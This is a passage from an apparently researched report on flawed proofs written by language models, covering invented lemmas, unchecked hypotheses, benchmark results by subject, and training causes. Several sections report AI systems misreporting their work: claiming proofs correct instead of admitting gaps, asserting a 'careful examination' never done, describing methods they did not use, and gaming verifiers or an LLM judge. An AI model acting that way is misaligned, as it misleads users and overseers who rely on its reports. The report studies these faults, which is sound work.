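The labels differ just as much. The proof about √m + √n used Euclid's lemma although m might not be prime. Petrov and colleagues' judges could have recorded this step as "logic" or "assumption", but only if it was the first error in the solution. Guo and colleagues would label it "Hidden Assumption", possibly with "Logic Violation" as a second label. Kong and colleagues, who give each proof a single label, would call it "Theorem Misapplication" unless they labeled a different error. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee would call it premise smuggling. In the Open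 Proof Corpus, the proof would only be marked incorrect. Averaging percentages from these studies would therefore give a meaningless number.

All of these studies also leave out faults in proofs that pass. If a model applies a theorem without checking a hypothesis that happens to hold, a lenient judge may accept the proof. Unchecked hypotheses could therefore be much more common than the errors they cause.

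Models rarely report their own failures. Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 solutions, among more than 1,700 incorrect ones, in which the model stated that it could not solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3, although every model was given a prompt stating that admitting uncertainty was much better than making an incorrect claim.

Companies can also leave out failed proofs when they publish results. Readers can't calculate a model's failure rate from the published proofs unless the company also discloses how many attempts the model made and how it chose which ones to release. If a model made ten attempts for each published proof, its failure rate could be 90% even if every published proof were correct.

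## Which areas of mathematics suffer most

A claim that language models are worst at analysis could mean that they fail most often there, that an unusually large share of their failures there are invented lemmas or dropped hypotheses, or that readers find these faults hardest to notice there. A subject can rank first by one of these measures and not by the others. For example, if a model fails half of its geometry proofs through miscalculation and a tenth of its analysis proofs through unchecked conditions, it fails more often in geometry even though it drops hypotheses more often in analysis.

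The studies in the previous section partly answer the question about failure rates, but not the other two. Guo and colleagues publish accuracy by subject, but break down error types by model and difficulty. Kong and colleagues list the subjects of their problems and the error types in separate tables. They also report which error types verifiers miss, but not in which subjects.

### Accuracy by subject

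Guo and colleagues tested ten models in mid-2025 and found that they did worse in geometry, number sequences, combinatorics and probability than in algebra and number theory. The researchers suspect that the models lack training in the methods of particular subjects, and they point to serious errors in proofs of two of the most basic facts of geometry.

The test made geometry harder than necessary. Its instructions prohibited coordinates, which models often use to turn geometry problems into algebra. The models also received only written descriptions, without diagrams. A low score under these rules doesn't show that a model would fail the same problem if it could choose its own method.

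The samples are also small, with the 200 problems spread over nine subjects, or about 22 each on average. If a model can prove 40% of all problems in a subject, its score on 22 of them will typically be off by about 10 percentage points by chance. Averaging over ten models doesn't remove this error, because all ten attempted the same problems.

Calculus does not stand out as a weak area in these results. Eight of the ten models scored higher on the undergraduate problems than on the senior high school ones, and the four undergraduate examples in the paper are all about derivatives, integrals or continuous functions.

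Kong and colleagues report scores for eleven models from 2026 by level. All eleven did worse on the qualifying-exam problems than on the undergraduate ones, by 17 points on average. But graph theory, geometry and topology make up 58% of the qualifying-exam problems, while geometry and graph theory make up only 8% of the undergraduate ones, so the drop could come from harder problems, different subjects or both.

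### Formal proofs in analysis

The most detailed recent results for a single subject come from *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 200 theorems, stated in Lean, from mathematical analysis, the study of limits, integrals and infinite processes. Half are undergraduate textbook exercises (Level I), and half are problems from doctoral qualifying exams (Level II). The models had to write proofs that Lean accepts.

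The main measure is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds:

| Model | Level I | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 16% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 3% |

Pu and colleagues also had three of the models prove the same theorems in ordinary prose. GLM-5.1, an open model, wrote 90 proofs on Level I and 75 on Level II that GPT-5.5 graded as correct. In Lean, with 32 attempts at each theorem, it solved just one on Level I and none on Level II. Its main difficulty was therefore writing Lean rather than finding an argument, so the Lean scores are not strong evidence that models are weak at analysis.

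The prose scores may be too high. When Kong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 at its highest setting on proofs chosen because they were hard to judge, it accepted about a quarter of the invalid ones. But lenient grading is unlikely to explain a gap between 90 and 1.

The gap also appears outside analysis. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found a similar one on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition that covers many subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of their selection in prose, while the best openly available formal prover solved less than 19% of the full collection.

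Most failed attempts in Lean referred to theorems that Lean could not find or left part of the proof unfinished. Dropped hypotheses were not a main cause, since Lean enforces every theorem's conditions. Sometimes the missing theorem existed and the model had only omitted part of its name. In other cases the model made up a plausible name by following the naming conventions of Mathlib, Lean's main library of theorems. An invented name is the closest formal equivalent of an invented lemma. Models also wrote "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, at steps where an informal proof might have had the word "clearly".

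The MA-ProofBench results are not an upper limit on what AI systems can formalize. The models had at most 32,000 tokens per attempt, and other systems have done far better on other problems, as the formal proofs for OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts show.

### Why separate tables are not enough

In Kong and colleagues' benchmark, 142 of the 245 problems are in analysis, differential equations, probability or statistics. GPT-5.5-xhigh made 12 errors that the team classifies as unjustified assumptions or misapplied theorems. The counts of subjects and errors are separate, so they show almost nothing about which areas have the highest concentrations of invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses.

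If all 12 errors were in those four subjects, the model made such an error on 8% of the problems there and on none of the others. If none were, the rates would be 0% and 12%. The published totals fit both cases. To settle this, a study would have to record the subject of each error and include far more than 12 errors.

### The argument from side conditions

Without such counts, the case for singling out analysis, partial differential equations and probability rests on three premises: theorems in these areas have more conditions, the conditions often fail in the cases mathematicians care about, and a formula looks the same whether or not they hold. Each premise is plausible, but comparing these areas with algebra and number theory is a good test of whether it sets them apart.

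**More conditions.** One qualifying-exam problem in MA-ProofBench is to prove that a closed convex set C in a reflexive Banach space contains a point nearest to any given point. A Banach space is a vector space with a notion of length and no missing limits, and reflexivity partly makes up for the lack of compactness in infinite dimensions. The result can fail if C is not convex. In the space of infinite lists from the earlier section on compactness, let C consist of the points 2e₁, (3/2)e₂, (4/3)e₃ and so on, where eₙ has a 1 in place n and 0 elsewhere. Their distances from the origin are 2, 3/2, 4/3, …, which approach 1 but never reach it, so no point of C is nearest to the origin.

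The exam question itself omits the condition that C must contain at least one point. A human reader takes this for granted, but Pu and colleagues had to add it to the Lean version because the empty set is closed and convex.

Algebra has similar conditions. For example, any map from a finitely generated commutative group onto itself that respects addition is one-to-one. "Finitely generated" means that finitely many elements produce all the others by addition and subtraction. The theorem fails without this condition. Deleting the first entry of an infinite list of integers respects addition, and every list can be produced this way, but (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 0, 0, …) both become the same list.

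Algebraists also work in different *characteristics*. The rule that a polynomial with zero derivative is constant holds only in characteristic 0. In characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, the nonconstant polynomial x² has derivative 2x = 0.

It is hard to compare the number of conditions in different areas, because one definition can include several. For example, "Let K be a field" includes all the rules of arithmetic and requires every number except 0 to have a reciprocal. Counting the conditions printed in theorems would partly measure how each area words its definitions.

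Analysts often study functions because they are not smooth, so a theorem that requires smoothness may not apply in the cases that matter to them. The rough random fields in Hairer's question are one example. Another is the standard exercise about a rod whose starting temperature doesn't match the temperature set at its ends.

Number theory is no safer. Consider the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. In this system,

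6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

and none of the four factors splits further, except in trivial ways such as taking out −1. So 6 has two different factorizations, and Euclid's lemma fails for 2. It divides the product on the right but neither factor, because half of 1 + √−5 is not in the system.

Unique factorization usually fails in imaginary quadratic fields, the fields obtained by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions. Each field has its own version of the whole numbers, and factorization is unique in only nine of these infinitely many fields.

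**No trace in the formula.** If two positive whole numbers have no common factor and their product is a square, both are squares. Many proofs in number theory use this fact. The same step is wrong for the numbers a + b√−5, since

(2 + √−5)(2 − √−5) = 9 = 3².

Any common divisor of 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 also divides their sum, 4, and their product, 9, and therefore 9 − 2 · 4 = 1, so the two factors are coprime. Yet neither is a square or minus a square, because squaring a + b√−5 gives √−5 the even coefficient 2ab, and here the coefficients are 1 and −1. The line "the factors are coprime, so each is a square" doesn't show that it relies on unique factorization, which fails here.

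Good mathematicians have assumed unique factorization where it fails. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé presented the Paris Academy with a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that assumed it in a larger number system than the integers. Joseph Liouville questioned the assumption at the same meeting, and Ernst Kummer had already shown that it can fail.

So none of the three premises separates analysis from algebra. A better reason to expect more dropped hypotheses in analysis is that a long proof there has to check conditions more often, which gives its author more chances to forget one. Unique factorization is a property of the number system, so an author who has established it can use it throughout the proof, but a dominating function works for one sequence of functions, and the next exchange of a limit and an integral needs a new one.

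The level of the problem may matter as much as the subject. School problems in number theory are mostly about whole numbers, which factor uniquely, so a model that assumes unique factorization without checking it will usually be right. This could explain the higher number theory scores that Guo and colleagues found, but their data don't test the explanation.

### GPT-5 and a covariance in probability

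In *Mathematical research with GPT-5*, Diez, da Maia and Nourdin (2025) describe an experiment in which GPT-5 overlooked a condition in a probability problem. A known theorem gave circumstances in which certain random sums approach the normal distribution. The mathematicians asked GPT-5 to find how fast the sums approach it.

Results of this kind use the *fourth cumulant* of a random variable X with mean 0, which is

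κ₄(X) = E[X⁴] − 3(E[X²])²,

where E stands for the expected value. It is 0 for a normal variable. Many other variables also have κ₄ = 0, but for the special variables in this theory, a fourth cumulant close to 0 forces the distribution to be close to normal.

Now take a sum X + Y. If E[XY], E[X³Y] and E[XY³] are all 0, expanding the fourth power gives

κ₄(X + Y) = κ₄(X) + κ₄(Y) + 6 Cov(X², Y²).

The last term is the *covariance* of the squares, E[X²Y²] − E[X²]E[Y²]. It is positive if X² and Y² tend to be large together and negative if one tends to be large when the other is small. If none of the three terms on the right can be negative, a small total makes each term small, so X and Y are each close to normal. If the covariance could be negative, it could cancel the other two terms, and a small total would not imply that X or Y is close to normal.

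The cancellation can happen when X and Y depend on a die roll and a coin toss. If the die lands on 1, X is 1 or −1, depending on the coin, and Y is 0. If it lands on 2, the roles of X and Y are swapped. Otherwise both are 0. Then κ₄(X) = κ₄(Y) = 1/6 − 3/36 = 1/12. X and Y are never both nonzero, so the covariance of their squares is 0 − 1/36. Adding six times this covariance to the two cumulants gives κ₄(X + Y) = 1/12 + 1/12 − 6/36 = 0, although neither X nor Y is close to normal.

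GPT-5 overlooked the fact that the covariance of the squares is never negative for the variables in the experiment. The mathematicians noticed the omission and had to point the model to the missing fact. The condition held, so the argument could be repaired. But an author who doesn't know that a condition is needed won't check it, and the formula for κ₄(X + Y) is correct whatever the sign of the covariance. The experiment was one guided conversation between specialists and a model from 2025, so it documents the fault but doesn't show how common it is.

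### Extremal cases in combinatorics

Proofs in combinatorics and olympiad geometry often rely less on large theorems and more on claims about the particular problem. Invented lemmas are therefore probably more common there than dropped hypotheses, especially lemmas about which case is the worst or what the figure looks like.

Guo and colleagues give a combinatorics example from the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Among n whole numbers in increasing order, with n at least 3, a pair is "interesting" if some other pair is exactly twice as far apart. The task is to prove that at most (n² − 3n + 4)/2 pairs are interesting.

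The model checked the lists (1, 2, 3), (0, 1, 2, 4) and (0, 1, 2, 4, 8), and stated that they reach the maximum. It then argued by induction that adding a number to a list of k numbers creates at most k − 1 new interesting pairs, which is how much the bound grows. It did not prove this limit, and only remarked that lists built by doubling gain as many interesting pairs as possible at each step.

The claim is false. In the list 0, 1, 4 the distances are 1, 3 and 4, and none is twice another, so no pair is interesting. Adding 6 gives the distances 1 through 6, which makes the pairs at distances 1, 2 and 3 interesting. The list had k = 3 numbers and gained three interesting pairs, not two. The model's argument left out the possibility that a new number can make old pairs interesting.

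The bound itself is true and has a short proof:

1. Let D be the distance between the smallest and largest numbers. A pair more than D/2 apart can't be interesting, because no pair is more than D apart.
2. The smallest and largest numbers form one such pair.
3. Each of the n − 2 numbers in between is more than D/2 from the smallest or from the largest, unless it lies exactly halfway. At most one number does.
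4. So at least 1 + (n − 3) = n − 2 pairs are not interesting. Subtracting n − 2 from the total of n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives the bound.

Guo and colleagues label the model's error "Over Generalization", their term for drawing a universal conclusion from a few cases. The examples show that the bound can't be improved for those values of n, but the model had to prove that no list exceeds it.

### The shape of the figure in geometry

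OpenAI's o4-mini made a similar mistake when Guo and colleagues asked it to prove the inscribed angle theorem. Let A, B and C lie on a circle with centre O, and let C and O be on the same side of line AB. The theorem is that angle ACB is half of angle AOB.

The model drew the line OC, which gives two isosceles triangles, OAC and OBC. It labelled their angles at C as x and y, and wrote that the angle ACB is x + y. This is true only if O lies inside the angle ACB. If A, B and C are at 0°, 80° and 120° on the circle, then x = 30° and y = 70°, so x + y = 100°, but the angle ACB is y − x = 40°.

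The model next claimed that the three angles at the centre add up to 360°. Here they are 120°, 40° and 80°, which add up to 240°. Both claims are correct in the figure most people would draw, but the proof needs a separate calculation for the other position of C.

In another proof, o4-mini never used one of the conditions in the problem. It had to show that the base angles of a trapezoid ABCD are equal if AB is parallel to CD, and AD and BC are equal and not parallel. The model drew perpendiculars from D and C to the line AB, with feet E and F. It showed that the triangles ADE and BCF are congruent and concluded that the trapezoid's angles at A and B are equal.

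The comment printed with the proof objects only that the triangles collapse when the shape is a rectangle. A more serious problem is that the proof never uses the condition that AD and BC are not parallel, and without it the result is false. In the parallelogram with A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0), C = (3, 1) and D = (1, 1), the two triangles are still congruent, but the angle at A is 45° and the angle at B is 135°, because F = (3, 0) lies beyond B and the triangle's angle at B is therefore outside the parallelogram. A correct proof has to use the missing condition to show where E and F can lie.

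These three examples show that the two faults also occur in school mathematics, where no theorem has a long list of technical conditions. But the models are old, and three examples are too few to show that such errors are typical of combinatorics or geometry.

### Typical conditions by area

For each area, the table lists one condition, a small case in which that condition fails, and the evidence that language models overlook such conditions.

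| Area | Condition that is easy to miss | Small counterexample | Evidence from model-written proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | One function with a finite integral dominates the whole sequence | Height n on (0, 1/n), otherwise 0 | Several documented proofs with unjustified limits |
| Differential equations | Initial and boundary values agree | Rod at temperature 1 with its ends at 0 | One briefly described proof |
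| Probability | The squares have nonnegative covariance | The die with X and Y | One experiment with GPT-5 |
| Topology | The space is compact | Translation of a line | Similar errors by several systems on one question |
| Number theory | Factorization is unique | 6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) | None for this condition; other missing conditions on one research question |
| Combinatorics | The bound holds for every case, not only the extremal one | Adding 6 to 0, 1, 4 | One documented proof |
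| Geometry | The point lies where the figure shows it | A, B and C at 0°, 80° and 120° | Two documented proofs |

The last column depends heavily on which areas experts have examined. The evidence for topology is relatively strong because Weinberger set a question that invites this mistake and then explained what was wrong with the answers. Nobody chose the First Proof questions to compare subjects, and a similar question about factorization might have produced just as many errors in number theory.

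## Why language models write such steps

Experts have found invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses in every area in the table above, so the causes probably lie more in how companies train language models than in any one subject. Training starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text from books, papers and websites. Later, in *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many problems, a program gives each attempt a score called the *reward*, and the model becomes more likely to write what scored well. Four features of this process could each produce these errors, and they can act together.

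### Proofs that leave out routine checks

A mathematician who writes "by dominated convergence" has usually found a dominating function but may not mention it, because colleagues can find it too. Suppose mathematicians check the theorem's conditions every time they use it but write down the check only one time in ten. A model that imitates their text well will leave out the check nine times out of ten, including when the conditions fail. Papers also rarely describe how an author found that a condition failed and changed the proof, so models have few such examples to learn from.

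Some model-written proofs leave out steps that mathematicians routinely omit. When Kong and colleagues used GPT-5.5-xhigh as a verifier, it rejected 95 proofs that experts had accepted. It was too strict in 94 of those cases, often because it objected to such omissions.

Even a model trained on flawless text would make some errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would mislabel statements in an even mix of valid and invalid ones. This matters most for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A condition in an obscure theorem may also appear only once, but a model could work it out by looking for a counterexample, which it can't do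 for a birthday.

The best objection to the imitation explanation is that published proofs skip easy steps and explain hard ones, while An and colleagues found that models often do the reverse. Imitation could explain a missing dominating function, but not this pattern.

It is well established that published proofs omit checks. This habit may cause the faults in model-written proofs, but that is still a conjecture. A direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same proofs, with the checks written out for only one of them.

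### Rewards for correct final answers

Much reinforcement learning in mathematics uses problems with a short final answer and rewards the model when a program finds that its answer matches the known one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a paper on DeepSeek's proof-writing model, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this reward an "unreliable proxy" for correct reasoning, because a model can also reach the right answer through flawed logic or a lucky error. They report that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and judge invalid proofs to be valid.

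For example, suppose that x and y are at least 0 and add up to 2, and the task is to find the largest possible value of xy. A model might write:

1. The expression xy stays the same if x and y swap places.
2. An expression with this property is largest when its variables are equal. *(Invented lemma)*
3. So x = y = 1, and the largest value is 1.

The answer is correct and earns the full reward, but line 2 is false. Swapping x and y also leaves x² + y² unchanged, yet x² + y² is 2 at x = y = 1 and 4 at x = 2, y = 0. A valid one-line proof is xy = x(2 − x) = 1 − (x − 1)² ≤ 1.

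A common training method called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose that two of eight attempts use the valid argument, four use the invented lemma and two give a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.75. All six correct attempts score 0.25 above it, so training reinforces each of them equally, whether it used the valid argument or the false lemma. On a problem where the lemma gives a wrong answer, such as one about x² + y², training would discourage its use. The model can therefore keep using the lemma if it gives the right answer on most of the training problems.

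*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment on a simplified version of the problem. A model has to produce a string of twelve digits, each 1 or 2, but the verifier checks only the last two. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings with the right ending earn the full reward, although only one of them is correct.

None of this shows that final-answer rewards caused the faults in real proofs. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, suggests that such rewards encourage models to guess an answer and check it rather than give up. It presents this as a conjecture, "without claiming causality", and leaves the training experiment to later work.

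Rewarding models for correct final answers can't be the only cause of such steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) compared three pairs of models on Putnam problems. One model in each pair had gone through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and the other had not. In all three pairs, clearly illogical steps were more common among the correct answers of the model without this training, by about 17 percentage points. The training may even reduce the fault overall, since it also teaches models to produce long working in which they can catch mistakes. But the two models in a pair may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

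### Rewards for proofs that a grader accepts

A problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer to check against a reference. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a verifier on proofs scored by experts and used its score as the reward for a second model that wrote proofs. The verifier gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a critical gap. Under its instructions, citing a paper does not remove the need to prove the result. The reward should therefore discourage invented lemmas, but only when the verifier detects them.

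The proof-writing model also had to assess its own proof. Apart from a formatting requirement, its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The self-assessment scores zero if the model calls a proof fully correct and the verifier gives it 0, or the other way round. If the self-assessment otherwise gets full marks, a proof with a fatal error earns:

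| | Verifier finds the error | Verifier misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| Model admits the error | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Model claims the proof is correct | 0 | 1 |

Admitting the error raises the reward by 0.24 if the verifier finds the error and lowers it by 0.24 if the verifier misses it. Admitting an error therefore raises the average reward only for kinds of error that the verifier finds more than half the time. For errors it finds less often, falsely claiming that the proof is correct gets a higher average reward, even though the reward was meant to encourage honesty.

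Invented lemmas may well be among the errors that a model misses when it checks proofs. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly accepted 112 invalid proofs, and in 51 of them the error it missed was an unjustified leap.

Models have learned to exploit graders in tasks related to proof writing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models asked to find a general rule explaining a set of examples produced outputs that met the verifier's criteria without doing the intended reasoning. In *Gaia2* (2026), an AI agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its output, which led a language-model judge to accept wrong results.

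Neither experiment involved proofs. Shao and colleagues describe a related weakness in the training of their verifier, which could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and making up the flaws. They trained another model to check whether the flaws were real, and by that model's ratings, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Models could plausibly also learn to write invented lemmas that graders miss, but these results do not show that they do.

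However, people often accepted the proofs that passed DeepSeek's verifier. Experts judged that DeepSeekMath-V2 had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These proofs came from an extensive search that started with 64 proofs of each problem and ran the verifier 64 times on each proof, so they show the model's best work rather than its typical proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a single attempt at each proof, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded that test, so the result doesn't account for errors that the verifier misses.

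### No credit for admitting a gap

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in exams. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever p is above 0.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs k points. The average score for answering is p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than k/(k + 1):

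| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They give a penalty of 2 for the 75% confidence threshold, but their formula gives 3.

For a proof, p is the chance that the grader accepts it. Suppose that a proof depends on three unproved claims, each independently true with probability 80%, and that a lenient grader accepts the proof if all three are true. Then p is 0.8³, or about 51%. The model should assert all three claims if rejection carries no penalty, but admit that it can't prove them if the penalty is 3. A strict grader would reject the proof even if all three claims were true, so asserting them would gain nothing.

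Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one could give partial credit. ADVANCEDMATHBENCH has a similar problem. Its prompt tells models that it is "much preferable to indicate your uncertainty" than to make incorrect claims, but a model's score depends only on how many of its proofs the verifier accepts. A proof that admits a gap at an essential step should fail just as one that hides it does, so admitting the gap earns no points.

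Instructions to admit ignorance or failure seem to have had only a modest effect on models from 2025. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about facts, such as which of two places lies further south, and found that some models contradicted themselves when the two places were swapped in the question. Allowing "N/A" as an answer slightly reduced these contradictions for most models. Most models in the Open Proof Corpus rarely admitted failure even when told to admit it.

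Changing the reward may work better than changing the prompt. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. After training with a reward for self-assessment, the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs of problems it couldn't fully solve. But the researchers also improved its proof writing, so the reward may not be the only cause.

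Skill may also matter. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), models received a reward for answering, without evidence, that a statement was "derivable", whether or not it was. Models that were better at producing program-checkable certificates bluffed less.

The main objection to this explanation is that the break-even formula shows which behaviour scores best, which may not be the behaviour that training produces. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes his work with Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical". Training that rewards outcomes does not always lead to overconfident claims, either. *Honesty Is a Race* cites an experiment in which such training produced a model that always answered "Unknown" on one of two deduction tasks.

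### Knowing a condition and using it

A simpler explanation is that the model hasn't learned the theorem's conditions. To test this for dominated convergence, a researcher could first ask a model to state the theorem, then give it a problem in which no dominating function has a finite integral, and finally ask for a counterexample showing that the theorem fails without that condition. If the model states the theorem correctly and produces a counterexample such as the rectangles of height n and width 1/n, but still exchanges the limit and the integral in the problem, it has learned the condition but failed to apply it.

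*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) made a similar comparison in formal logic, testing 24 models on proofs in a simple notation that a program can check. Models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when they saw the same inference on its own, and even the best models were inconsistent in this way. The tasks required no knowledge of mathematical theorems, so a forgotten theorem can't explain the errors. For the same reason, the results don't show whether models fail in the same way with the conditions of real theorems.

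The proof about the shortest curve contains a small example of this with real mathematics. The model stated the missing condition when it wrote "If C is a minimizer", but its next sentence treated the condition as true.

The GPT-5 covariance case is harder to classify. The model may have lacked the fact about the sign, or it may have had the fact but failed to identify that the argument needed it.

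### What the written reasoning reveals

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for steps that a model wrote without comment but called illogical when asked about them separately. They used 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with a correct answer. A language model then picked out the steps that the answer depended on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers reviewed by hand the solutions it flagged.

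One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 4c² = 14, so c is not a whole number. It then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n greater than 1, but its solution contains no such examination.

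The missing proof is short. Divide out any common factor, so that no number above 1 divides all of a, b and c.

- For n = 2, the numbers 2a² and 4c² must leave the same remainder when divided by 3. A square leaves 0 or 1, so 2a² leaves 0 or 2 and 4c² leaves 0 or 1. Both remainders are therefore 0, which means that 3 divides a and c. Then 9 divides 3b², so 3 divides b as well, a contradiction.
- For n ≥ 3, b must be even because 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ − 2aⁿ. Then 8 divides bⁿ, so 4 divides 2aⁿ and a is even. It follows that 8 divides 4cⁿ, so c is even too, which is again a contradiction.

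In a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed that its own step was obviously invalid. DeepSeek-R1 classified its own flagged steps as clearly illogical. The shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When the models were rerun on problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the new attempts contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%.

In a second conversation, the model is directed to a single step and asked whether it is invalid, so its verdict shows that it can recognise the error when asked. Arcuschin and colleagues take these verdicts as a sign that the models were aware of the errors, but the verdicts don't show that the models recognised them while writing. Kong and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in GPT-5.5-xhigh, which made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs but missed many in other proofs. Avoiding errors and spotting them therefore seem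 to be partly separate skills.

Longer reasoning does not always make a model more open about what it doesn't know. On the factual questions, Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. The share of questions for which at least one of ten attempts ended in "unknown" fell from 27.1% to 6.5%, and for some questions the model made up grounds for a definite answer in its longer reasoning.

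A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes sums such as 36 + 59. Internally, the model combined addition with remembered patterns about numbers of similar size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The words "careful examination" in a proof are therefore poor evidence that the model examined anything, and the model may have had some internal sign of a gap even if the proof expresses no doubt.

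## Why readers miss them

A phrase like "careful examination" does little harm if the reader looks for the examination and notices that it is missing. Researchers in mathematics education have studied whether people read proofs this way. The studies below used short proofs by human authors, so they describe the habits readers bring to a model-written proof but don't test how people read such proofs.

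One simple, testable explanation is that readers check whether a line is true more readily than whether it follows from earlier lines. If so, they would tend to miss both an invented lemma that is true and a theorem used without checking a condition that happens to hold.

### What students check

Selden and Selden interviewed eight undergraduates individually, for about an hour each, early in a course on writing proofs. Each student judged four arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Earlier students had written all four, and only one is a valid proof.

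At first, the students got 15 of the 32 verdicts right and 8 wrong, and were unsure about the other 9. By the end they had 26 right. The interviewer, who also taught their course, kept asking questions that made them look again, but never told them which arguments were valid. The students could therefore find many of the errors, but rarely did on a first reading.

The argument that misled them most at first begins like this:

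1. Let n be a positive whole number such that n² is a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m for some positive whole number m.
3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).

Line 2 is exactly what the argument was supposed to prove. That line is true, and the algebra in line 3 is correct, but nothing before line 2 justifies it. Only two of the eight students rejected the argument at first, and four called it a proof. One student said she could "see it better than the rest". Selden and Selden concluded that the students mostly checked details such as the algebra, and that many judged an argument by whether it felt as if it made sense.

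In *Proof Validation in Real Analysis* (2005), Alcock and Weber asked 13 mathematics majors to judge a flawed proof. According to Weber, six rejected it, but only two gave a legitimate mathematical reason. Most students did not work out what was supposed to justify each step. A reader who skips this could easily accept the earlier step from "√n is increasing" to "√n tends to infinity", because both lines are true.

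### What mathematicians check

Inglis and Alcock gave six short arguments to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates and tracked their eye movements. Four of the six are especially relevant here:

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes n = 3m, as above | 0 | 11 |
| Relies on a false auxiliary claim about primes | 0 | 8 |
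| Goes from "3 divides n²" to "3 divides n" without giving a reason | 5 | 4 |
| The argument Selden and Selden consider valid | 7 | 11 |

If readers check whether a line is true more readily than whether it follows, they should accept the true but unjustified line more often than the false claim. The undergraduates did, by 11 to 8, but with 18 people a difference of three could easily be chance. The mathematicians caught both errors every time.

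They disagreed about the third argument, but probably not because some overlooked the missing reason. Weber had shown the same argument to eight other mathematicians, who all noticed that Euclid's lemma would fill the gap but were unsure whether a student on that course was allowed to use it without saying so.

The eye movements suggest that mathematicians put more work into connecting the lines. Their eyes moved between lines an average of 78.8 times per proof, compared with 53.3 for the undergraduates, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. For the argument about primes, Inglis and Alcock also counted how often a reader looked from a line to the one before it and back, which they took as a sign of searching for a warrant. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that did not, compared with 5.0 more times for the undergraduates.

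Those two figures are weaker evidence than they look. Six steps needed a warrant and two did not, so a reader who looked back more often at every step would also show a larger difference. Also, eye movements cannot show whether a reader found the right warrant.

### When experts switch from proof to examples

Weber's study shows more of what experts do at a difficult step. He asked his eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged up to eight arguments in number theory, which was not a research field for any of them. They considered 225 assertions in total:

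| What the mathematician did | Assertions |
|---|---|
| Accepted it at once without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after giving an informal reason | 33 |
| Accepted it after testing examples | 19 |
| Accepted it after proving it | 15 |
| Accepted it for some other reason | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

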